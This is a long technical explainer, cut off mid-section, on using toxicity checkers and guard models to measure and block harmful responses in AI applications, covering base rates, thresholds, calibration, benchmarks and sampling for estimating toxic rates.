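# Using toxicity checkers to measure and block harmful responses in production AI applications

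## What is a toxicity check, and what can a developer do with one?

A toxicity check is an automatic judgement about whether a piece of text is abusive. In an application built on a large language model, such as a shopping assistant or a homework tutor, a second model, called the checker, reads the response that the first model has just written and returns a score or a yes/no verdict. Checkers are attractive because they are fast. The developer of a busy assistant cannot read several hundred thousand responses a day. Protect AI's documentation page *Toxicity Scanner* lists an average of about 100 milliseconds for its checker to assess a short text on an ordinary cloud server.

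Because an assistant in ordinary use rarely produces toxic text, a checker can classify almost every response correctly and still raise more false alarms than there are toxic responses to find. This affects anything a developer might do with the checker.

### What counts as toxic

The usual meaning of "toxicity" comes from Perspective API, a free service for scoring online comments that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

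Under this definition, a comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the people who labelled the training data followed a looser rule. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Their paper, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, points out that the labelling instructions treated the two conditions as alternatives, so rudeness alone was enough. It also cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that toxicity makes people leave. The second condition fits an assistant badly anyway, since there is one user and no discussion. The first condition still applies, and covers language that insults, demeans or threatens somebody.

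That still leaves many cases open, so a developer needs a written policy to decide them. A user may ask for a story with a foul-mouthed villain, or for an explanation of a slur. The rules of *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, let characters in a narrative say things that the system should not say in its own voice, and permit hateful views in an educational context (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Another developer could reasonably decide otherwise. Readers also disagree about what is toxic. In the survey of 17,280 people behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, LGBTQ+ respondents, young adults and people who had themselves been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. An application's toxic rate is therefore defined only relative to a policy, as the true share of responses that careful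 human reviewers applying that policy would call toxic.

Toxicity is also only a small part of harmful output. AILuminate has twelve hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Polite instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful but not toxic. Conversely, sneering at a user for being a lawyer is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but falls outside AILuminate's "hate" category, which covers sensitive personal characteristics but not profession, politics or criminal history.

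This makes it easy for a developer to choose the wrong checker. Microsoft offers an evaluator for hateful and unfair content that grades responses from 0 to 7 and, by default, passes anything up to 3. Negative remarks about an individual that don't refer to a social group score 2 or 3, so they pass. A developer who used this evaluator to measure how often an assistant is rude to customers would get a reassuring number even if the assistant was often rude.

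### Where the checker sits

A toxicity checker can run at several points as an application handles a user's message. The application adds the generation prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the message and sends both to the model. The model writes a response, which the application displays and logs.

A toxicity check can run on logged responses after users have read them. Microsoft describes this for its Foundry platform as continuous evaluation of production traffic "at a sampled rate". This lets a developer measure toxicity in real responses without slowing the application, but it can't stop users from seeing harmful ones.

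A developer can also use a toxicity check in a test replay, running a fixed set of user messages through a new version of the application before release and checking the responses. But the application keeps changing after the test. Microsoft warns that updates to the underlying model can shift its behaviour in ways that a test set does not always reveal, which is a reason to repeat the replay on a schedule and keep monitoring the log.

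Finally, a developer can place the checker between the model and the user. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* lists the steps: receive the user's message, generate a response, send it to the checker, then display either the response or a placeholder. A check on the user's message can run while the model is still writing, but a check on the finished response has to run afterward, which adds to the user's wait. In the guide's example, the checker blocks the response to a request for a detailed scene from a violent film, a response that many developers would have been happy to show.

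A developer can use a checker in these positions in three ways. The first is to check a sample of logged responses and report what percentage is toxic. The second is to tune prompts by replaying the same messages under two generation prompts and keeping the one that produces the lower percentage of toxic responses. The third is to block flagged responses before anyone sees them.

Which mistakes matter depends on how the developer uses the checker. A report needs only an accurate total, so a wrong verdict on one response does no damage if the developer can estimate how many such verdicts there are. A comparison of two prompts can still be valid with a biased checker if the bias is about the same under both prompts. It may not be, because a prompt that changes the assistant's style may also change how often the checker errs. A gate acts on each verdict separately, so every false alarm keeps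 a harmless answer from the user who asked for it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most checkers return a score, commonly between 0 and 1. The score's meaning depends on how the checker's makers trained the model. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes an early classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia, for which about ten people labeled each comment. The score predicted the fraction of people who would see an attack when the model was trained on that fraction. Training on the majority verdict instead made the score the probability that a majority would see an attack, and neither version measured how vicious the comment was.

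The developer picks a threshold, and any response that scores at or above it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more toxic responses but also flags more harmless ones. Protect AI's default is 0.5. Researchers who used Perspective often chose 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that many never reported the threshold they used.

Some tools don't apply a threshold. The toxicity test described in Amazon Web Services' *Toxicity* returns the average score over the responses, which is a poor estimate of the share of responses that are toxic when toxic text is rare. The page's example, a harmless passage about a robbery, scores about 0.0013. If 999 responses score that and one toxic response scores 1, the average is about 0.0023, and more than half of it comes from the harmless responses.

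Once the threshold is fixed, three numbers describe how well the checker performs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of toxic responses that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are toxic. People often confuse these measures, which can lead to large errors when toxic responses are rare.

Take an assistant that gives 200,000 responses a day, of which 0.1%, or 200, are toxic. Its checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The figures are illustrative, and one day's results look like this:

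| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 999 | 198,801 | 199,800 |
| Total | 1,179 | 198,821 | 200,000 |

The checker finds 180 of the 200 toxic responses and misses 20. It also flags 999 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 180 out of 1,179, or about 15%. The flagged rate, the share of all responses that the checker flags, is 0.59%, nearly six times the true toxic rate.

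Rarity is the whole explanation. For every toxic response there are 999 harmless ones. On average the checker flags 0.9 of the single toxic response and 0.5% of the 999, which is about five. Five false alarms then stand beside 0.9 of a true one. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × toxic rate) / (sensitivity × toxic rate + false positive rate × (1 − toxic rate))

The formula includes the toxic rate, so a checker's precision depends on how common toxic responses are. If 1% of the assistant's responses were toxic, the same checker would have a precision of about 65%. On a test set where half the responses are toxic, it would reach 99%. A developer who sees the 99% in a product description will get much lower precision in production, where toxic responses are much rarer. At a toxic rate of 0.1% and the same sensitivity, the checker could flag only about one in 1,100 harmless responses, instead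 of one in 200, for even half of its flags to be right.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal the problem. The checker in the table is 99.5% accurate, but a checker that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Individual scores can mislead for the same reason. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores using a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose nine in ten texts that score 0.9 in such a collection are toxic. The odds that a text is toxic start even, and a score of 0.9 multiplies them by nine. In the assistant's traffic, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the same score raises them to 9 to 999, which is a chance of under 1%.

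The check is still a very good filter for human review. In the example, a flagged response is about 150 times as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. A reviewer who reads the day's 1,179 flagged responses will find 180 toxic ones, compared with one or two in a random sample of the same size. But if the application blocks every flagged response without human review, it withholds more than five harmless answers for each toxic one it stops.

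### Origins in comment moderation

The first of these tools did rely on human judgment. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to study attacks across 63 million Wikipedia comments, far more than anyone could label. In a random sample, people judged 0.9% of comments to be attacks, and at the chosen threshold the classifier had a sensitivity of 63%, a false positive rate of 0.34% and a precision of 63%. These figures are respectable, but attacks were nine times as common there as toxic responses are in the running example, where the rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 16%.

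Perspective followed in 2017. According to the launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, Google tested it with the New York Times, whose moderators reviewed about 11,000 comments a day before posting them. The scores were meant to help the moderators work faster. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Researchers meanwhile used the comment classifier to score machine-written text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective and counted anything at 0.5 or above as toxic. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for half of even the harmless openings. That half is not the share of continuations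 that were toxic, which would be about 2.7% if every prompt carried the same risk.

The study also contains an early sign that Perspective is less reliable on text written by a model. Three of its authors judged a sample of texts themselves, and their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for 100 human-written documents but 0.65 for 100 texts written by the model GPT-2.

Those were raw models, trained only to continue text. Models trained further to follow instructions produce much less toxic text. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu found this with seven small open models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026). On non-toxic prompts, their toxicity figure for Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 20.3% in the raw model to 2.6% in the instruction-tuned version. They define the figure loosely, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

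Microsoft took the step from comment classifiers to a general method for AI products in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023). One language model plays the user, following templates that experts wrote for each kind of harm, and the product under test replies. GPT-4 then grades the conversation against written guidelines, which include a rule for what counts as a defect, such as a severity of 7 or more out of 10. The defect rate is the share of conversations that meet this rule. For hateful content, three anonymous models had defect rates of 14.9%, 14.4% and 13.2%.

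Magooda and colleagues treat these rates as relative because the simulated users steer conversations towards trouble. The rates are useful for comparing two systems or two fixes on the same test set, but not for estimating how often harm occurs in the world. The researchers also suggest treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound on the real amount, because missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. However, the measured amount can exceed the real amount when toxic responses are rare. On a test set where 15% of responses are toxic, the checker from the running example would flag 13.9%. On the assistant's daily traffic, where 0.1% are toxic, it flags 0.59%.

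## Which checkers are in use, and how accurate are they?

The checker in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Few real checkers come close to that on public tests. The makers of checkers usually publish other figures, which look better but are less useful to a developer. Checkers also differ in what they require from the developer, which matters most when the policy changes.

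### How each type works

Small encoder classifiers are the oldest type of checker still in wide use. An encoder is a language model that processes a whole text at once and converts it into a list of numbers, without generating any text. A final layer combines those numbers into a score, using weights learned from human-labelled examples. As OpenAI noted in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier is not given the written policy. It learns the boundary between allowed and disallowed text from the examples, so a developer who changes the policy has to relabel examples and retrain the model.

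A developer who downloads a finished encoder also adopts its makers' policy on what counts as toxic. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective API, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Some newer encoders let the developer add a category without training. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents models that read a list of category labels together with the text and score each label. However, a short label leaves little room for exceptions, such as one for dialogue in a story.

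With a hosted moderation service, the provider runs the classifier and the developer only sends it text. The developer needs no labelled data, but can't change the policy beyond ignoring some categories or moving a threshold. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and has thirteen fixed categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that the model may change while its name stays the same.

Perspective API was the best known of these services, but it will close within weeks. Jigsaw stopped handling requests from new users in February 2026 and offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people want a standalone tool for this job. Evidence on what users are switching to is anecdotal. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one poster writes that the company's customers use an AI feature that can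 do everything Perspective did and can be adapted to each community. Another user in the thread asked whether to switch to general language models and was told yes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend openly downloadable models with a fixed version, and have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can compare a successor with it. A developer who has been reporting a flagged rate from Perspective should use it to score a sample of responses before the service closes, and keep the results. Without them, the developer can't tell how the old rates relate to the new checker's.

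Guard models began in 2023 with Llama Guard, which Meta made by further training its general language model Llama on labelled conversations. The prompt contains a list of hazard categories followed by the conversation, and the model writes "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score, the developer reads the probability the model assigned to "unsafe". Other companies and research groups copied the design. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several of these models, including ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma 2 in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and WildGuard, built on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Some later guards, such as GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before the verdict.

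Sources disagree on how far a developer can change a guard model's policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes Llama Guard as adaptable without retraining, so an administrator could add a rule against mentioning cryptocurrencies. But in *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) count it among the models whose categories are fixed in the weights. Their results give some support to this view. On a test built from unfamiliar policies, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score (a common accuracy measure, from 0 to 100) of 73.7, compared with 86.7 for a guard trained to follow any written policy.

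That better guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, is similar to the next type of checker, the LLM judge. A judge is a general language model that receives the full written policy and the response, and returns a verdict. The developer needs no training data, only a policy clear enough to apply, and can change the policy by editing its text. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), by OpenAI and the safety organisation ROOST, covers how to word policies and how long they should be.

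A judge's policy is easy to edit, but according to *Case as Judge* (2026), minor changes in wording can alter decisions about the same content. A developer should therefore measure the error rates again after every edit. It also helps to know which rule the judge was applying. One prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks the model for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy, and a text search can confirm that the quoted rule exists. The prompt asks for these after the decision, so they help an auditor but can't improve the decision.

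Developers can also convey a policy to a checker through past decisions. The system in *Case as Judge* stores decided cases and classifies a new text by a vote among the labels of all sufficiently similar ones, so changing the policy means relabelling the stored cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave past cases to two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability instead of prose. The cases generally helped Jev tell harmful posts from harmless ones, but often changed only how many posts Laya flagged. A developer could easily mistake that kind of shift for a change in the assistant's responses.

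Another type of checker needs no second model. In *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), Hu, Piet and colleagues introduced MULI, which uses the probabilities that the generating model assigns to the possible first words of its response. Toxic requests shift these probabilities, for instance towards the opening of a refusal, even when the model goes on to comply. A simple regression turns the probabilities into a score. The developer needs access to the probabilities and some labelled examples, and must refit the regression when the policy or the generating model changes. MULI scores the user's request, though, so it can't measure how often the responses are toxic.

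### Why the usual scores mislead

Most published comparisons use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It is high only when both are high. Minko and colleagues tested a range of checkers on two public benchmarks, Aegis 2.0 and the multilingual PolyGuard. These are the F1 scores for judging responses:

| Checker | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 80.4 | 79.2 |
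| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 82.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 8 billion | 85.4 | 64.4 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 74.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 64.7 | 54.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 74.2 | 41.0 |

The ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. NemotronGuard scores highest on Aegis 2.0 but is 15 points behind the leader on PolyGuard. Newer and larger models aren't reliably better, since Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3 on both benchmarks.

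F1 includes precision, so it also falls when toxic text is rare. The checker from the running example has an F1 of about 94 on a test set that is half toxic, but about 26 on the assistant's own traffic at the same threshold.

F1 can also rank a checker that hardly any developer would choose above a better one. Suppose checker A has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, while checker B has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. On the balanced test set, A scores higher, with an F1 of 90 against 82 and an accuracy of 90% against 85%. On the assistant's 200,000 daily responses, A catches 180 toxic responses and raises 19,980 false alarms, while B catches 140 and raises 999.

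A more useful figure is sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate. The tester raises the threshold until the checker flags only, say, 1% of the harmless texts, then measures the share of toxic texts it still flags. The result doesn't depend on the proportion of toxic texts in the test set, and it reflects performance near the threshold a developer would use.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high for an assistant with a toxic rate of 0.1%, since it means about 2,000 false alarms a day. Testing at a lower rate takes far more data. To see just ten false positives at a rate of 0.1%, a tester needs 10,000 harmless texts. Benchmarks also contain many borderline cases, and XSTest, a commonly used one, is designed to catch checkers that wrongly flag harmless text. Ordinary traffic, such as questions about delivery times, is easier to classify, so the false positive rate at a given threshold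 will probably be lower there. The benchmark figure is useful for choosing between checkers, but it can't replace a measurement on the application's own responses.

### What reasoning does to the errors

Measuring sensitivity at a low false positive rate has changed conclusions most for checkers that reason before they answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares the same models with and without written reasoning on nine safety benchmarks. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but for a version of Llama 3 8B trained as a safety classifier, it cut sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

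Overconfidence explains much of the loss. The researchers stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and measured the probability it then gave to "unsafe". For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. On average, the model also became steadily more certain of its false alarms. When a false alarm scores close to 1, raising the threshold enough to remove it also removes correct verdicts.

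In this study, responses were harder to check than users' messages. The general reasoning model QwQ-32B, tested with its reasoning switched off, had a sensitivity of 54.1% at the 1% rate on WildGuard's prompts but only 21.1% on the same benchmark's responses. Its sensitivity was 20.0% on responses from BeaverTails and 7.4% on those from SafeRLHF.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard, with LeanGuard, a much smaller encoder with 395 million parameters. Na trained LeanGuard on the same 127,465 labelled examples as GuardReasoner, but without the reasoning that accompanies each label. LeanGuard's average F1 over thirteen public test sets of prompts, responses and refusals was 82.9, close to the 82.1 scored by the version of GuardReasoner with about a billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, however, LeanGuard's sensitivity was 44.8%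 and GuardReasoner's only 10.1%. If those rates held on the assistant's traffic, LeanGuard would find about 90 of the day's 200 toxic responses and GuardReasoner about 20, each with some 2,000 false alarms.

The gap between LeanGuard and GuardReasoner can't be attributed entirely to reasoning, because the two also differ in architecture and original training. Na ran a cleaner comparison by training one small Llama model with and without reasoning. F1 was 81.4 either way, but the comparison didn't measure the effect of reasoning at the strict threshold. The best evidence on that is still from Chegini and colleagues, who switched reasoning on and off within the same models and found lower sensitivity with it on, matching the direction of the gap above.

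The reasoning may also come too late to affect the verdict. When Na had GuardReasoner redo its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Besides being fast, LeanGuard can be trained on less data. It still reached an F1 of 81.4 with a quarter of the training examples, about 32,000, so a team that can get that many labels could manage to retrain it for a new policy.

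### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

A checker's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 should be toxic. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups verdicts by the checker's confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

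In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) measured the calibration of ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that reads text and images and gives a score without reasoning. Its calibration error was 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after all its scores were rescaled with a single constant. The comparison was GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard. Because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, developers can adjust very little: any threshold in between gives practically the same verdicts. At a 1% false positive rate, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

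ResponseGuard's calibrated score also helped identify the cases it was more likely to get wrong. With the least certain half of the cases set aside, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A developer could send the uncertain half to a person or a slower model.

Na trained ResponseGuard on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL, using the inputs and labels but not the reasoning. But the two guards have different underlying models, and Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks. As with Perspective's scores, good calibration on a benchmark doesn't mean good calibration in production, where toxic text is much rarer. Models that skip the reasoning also aren't always well calibrated. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence often helped to pick out cases for human review but was not consistently calibrated, and that Laya's was less useful.

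Asking an LLM judge to state its confidence works badly. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a confidence between 0 and 100, its average sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Scores taken from the probability of the verdict word, without reasoning, gave 30.6%. The stated numbers also take only a few distinct values, so no threshold gives exactly the false positive rate the developer wants. A judge is therefore less useful through an interface that returns only text than through one that also returns word probabilities.

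### Where reasoning guards and judges do better

The case for reasoning is stronger when the policy is new. Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One trained a guard that can run with or without reasoning and tested it on policies from categories it had not been trained on. Reasoning raised its F1 from 86.6 to 88.2. The gain is small, and the test used users' messages, with labels generated by language models and spot-checked by people. On the same test, raising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its F1 from 86.7 to 77.7.

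OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives results for an even harder task, in which the model receives several policies at once and a text counts as correct only if the verdict is right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3% of texts right, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was made from and 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking, so training a model to follow policies evidently helps. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-safeguard, with an F1 of 81.0 against 79.3. General models have improved since October 2025, so a current one would probably be more accurate than those tested here.

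Large guards also do well on multilingual responses. In a comparison by Minko and colleagues, YuFeng-XGuard beat the best small encoder on them by 20 points. Na reports that GuardReasoner-VL scored 78.7 on harmful prompts and ResponseGuard scored 75.9, a difference due mostly to images.

All of these results are in F1 or accuracy, so they don't show whether the advantage would hold at a low false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues found some partial remedies for reasoning models. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its sensitivity on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate, but they still got better results without reasoning. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning also worked well, but they tested that on detecting made-up facts, not on safety.

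The evidence favours a trained classifier when the toxicity policy rarely changes and the developer can get the labels. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its own judge model, gpt-oss-safeguard. A judge model makes more sense in the first weeks of a product, when there are few labels and the policy changes often.

### What the checker is measured against

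Every figure so far measures agreement with labels made by people or machines, and human labellers, like other readers, disagree about borderline cases. Hartmann and colleagues would like a score to show how many people would object to a text, as one version of the early Wikipedia classifier did, rather than how confident the model is. Developers could then recognise a contested response by its middling score.

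Labelling errors especially distort sensitivity measured at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a perfect checker scores every toxic text above every harmless one, but 2% of the test texts labelled "harmless" are really toxic. If the tester allows 1% false positives, the threshold can flag only half of those mislabelled texts. Their scores are like those of the correctly labelled toxic texts, so the checker also flags only half of those, and its measured sensitivity is 50%. Labelling errors may partly explain some of the poor results on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. A developer who tests a checker should reread the highest-scoring "harmless" responses before counting them as false positives.

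Mazzoni and Failla note that benchmarks also differ in how they define hate, abuse and toxicity. In PluRule, one of the datasets they include, each comment is judged by the rules of its own Reddit community. When a checker's definition doesn't match the benchmark's, its score can be low. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of Perspective, whose F1 against human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress did not exceed 33 at any threshold.

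Even with a settled definition, the words alone may not show whether a response is toxic. "You are a worthless idiot" is abusive as a reply to a question about a refund, but correct as a translation of a French insult. Perspective scored each text in isolation, so it could not distinguish the two cases. Classifiers without context also tend to flag replies that quote hateful language to oppose it, and to miss hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. LeanGuard and most guard models can read the user's message along with the response, and developers should provide both.

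Some checkers read only part of a long response. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so it would have missed an insult in the third paragraph of a long answer. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner while reading at most 512 tokens (pieces of words), but Na points out that most benchmark texts are short or have the decisive passage near the start. A developer can split long responses into parts and check each one, but this causes more false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless parts, a harmless response split into five has up to a 2.5% chance of being flagged.

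Language can affect accuracy more than any of this. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The common threshold of 0.7 flags only the English insult. If an assistant answers in both languages, its developer needs labelled responses in each, because a checker with good overall sensitivity can still miss nearly everything in one of them.

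## How is production traffic sampled to estimate a toxic rate?

Reviewers who know the policy can label a sample of responses to estimate the toxic rate without relying on a checker's verdicts. Even if they label every response correctly, the estimate can still differ from the true rate because the sample may contain too many or too few toxic responses by chance. This sampling error is large relative to the true rate when toxic responses are rare. Before drawing the sample, the developer also has to decide what the rate is a percentage of.

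### A percentage of what?

The assistant in the running example gives 200,000 responses a day, of which 200 are toxic. Suppose these responses belong to 40,000 conversations with 20,000 users, and that the toxic ones all fall in 80 conversations with 60 users. The same events then give three different rates:

| Denominator | With toxic text | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 200,000 | 0.1% |
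| Conversations | 80 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Users | 60 | 20,000 | 0.3% |

Published rates differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while 0.01% of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These rates measure users' distress, not toxic responses, but for both kinds of rate it is a mistake to compare one company's user rate with another's message rate.

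A user rate also grows with the length of the period. If each of the assistant's users had a 0.3% chance of seeing a toxic response on any day, independently of other days, about 2.1% of daily users would see one within a week, while the response rate would still be 0.1%.

Social media companies usually count views. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that a post can have a million views or none, so the number of violating posts is a poor measure of how many people saw them. A chatbot's response normally has one reader, so the toxic rate is the same whether it is counted by responses or by views. The two rates differ if users share conversations publicly, or if the application stores an answer and shows it to everyone who asks a similar question.

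The response rate is the natural choice for comparing two versions of an application. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of conversation turns. The user rate is better for reporting how many people an assistant has insulted, but it needs a different sample, because a user who received one harmless response may also have received a toxic one. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) suggest sampling users first, then sampling from what each one saw, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

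The estimate can be badly wrong if the sampling method doesn't match the denominator. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. Suppose each of the assistant's 80 affected conversations contains 25 responses, so that on average one in ten of those responses is toxic. Taking one response from each of the day's 40,000 conversations would then find about eight toxic ones, or 0.02%, which is a fifth of the true rate among responses. Weighting each sampled response by the number of responses in its conversation would correct this. For its later usage statistics, OpenAI instead sampled evenly over messages, which changed some of the reported shares, according to its *Download data and methodology*.

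### Simple random samples

The simplest method is to pick responses from the log uniformly at random. At a toxic rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 toxic responses, though 6 or 15 would not be unusual. A developer who finds 10 can report a rate of 0.1% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The ends of the interval are the rates at which a sample of this size would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 10 or more toxic responses (the lower end) or 10 or fewer (the upper end).

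The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for such small counts. Here it gives 0.04% to 0.16%, which is too low at both ends. With only two toxic responses, the lower end would be negative.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many toxic responses the sample contains. The margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. Ten toxic responses give a margin of about 60% either way. For a 20% margin, reviewers need to find about 100, which means reading 100,000 responses. For a 10% margin, they need to read 384,000, almost two full days of traffic. Even the sample of 10,000 would take 83 hours to read at half a minute per response.

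The size of the log hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A sample of 10,000 responses is about as precise for an assistant with 200 million daily responses as for one with 200,000. Small developers therefore need nearly as many labels as large ones for the same precision.

Sampling whole conversations saves effort, since reviewers often have to read the earlier turns anyway, but it makes the estimate less precise because toxic responses cluster in a few conversations. A random 2,000 of the assistant's conversations would contain about 10,000 responses and, on average, 10 toxic ones. These would come from only about four conversations, so the estimate would change considerably if the sample happened to include two or seven such conversations instead. The interval widens to roughly 0.03% to 0.26%, and further if some conversations contain many more toxic responses than others. Reviewers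 of individually sampled responses can still read the whole conversation for context, provided that they label only the sampled response.

### When the sample contains no toxic responses

A small team might read 500 responses and find nothing toxic. This would happen about 61% of the time even if the true rate were 0.1%, so it is poor evidence that the assistant produces no toxic responses. The sample still puts an upper limit on the rate. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

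The rule comes from the probability that a sample of n responses contains no toxic ones, which is (1 − p)^n if the toxic rate is p. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who finds no toxic responses in 3,000 can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For the team that read 500 responses, the limit is 0.6%, six times the assistant's true rate. Software that calculates a two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

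When violations are too rare to estimate precisely, Meta reports an upper limit on their rate. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit. The limit depends on the sample size as well as the traffic, so if a team halves its sample and again finds no violations, its limit doubles even though the assistant has not changed. Meta warns that small changes in its limits may not reflect a real difference.

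### Sampling by score

Reviewers spend most of their time on responses that are obviously harmless. Meta reduces this waste for some violations by sampling more heavily where they are more common, such as in Groups if violations are viewed more often there than in the main feed. A checker's scores make it possible to do this for individual responses, by sampling higher-scoring ones more heavily. The checker only affects which responses the reviewers read, and the reviewers decide which ones are toxic.

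Dobi and colleagues describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, a site where users post and collect images. The system has run daily for more than a year and estimates the share of views that go to posts that violate a policy. A language model does most of the labelling, so its errors also affect the estimate, but the sampling method works equally well with human labels.

The system first gives each post a sampling weight:

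weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent γ (gamma) controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. At zero the score has no influence, and higher values concentrate the sample on the highest-scoring posts. The exponent ν (nu) does the same for views. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε (epsilon) gives every post some chance of selection. Without it, a violating post with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no later correction could account for it. Posts that have not been scored yet get a substitute score, such as the day's median.

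A model's response is normally seen once, so a developer can set the views to 1, leaving:

weight = score^γ + ε

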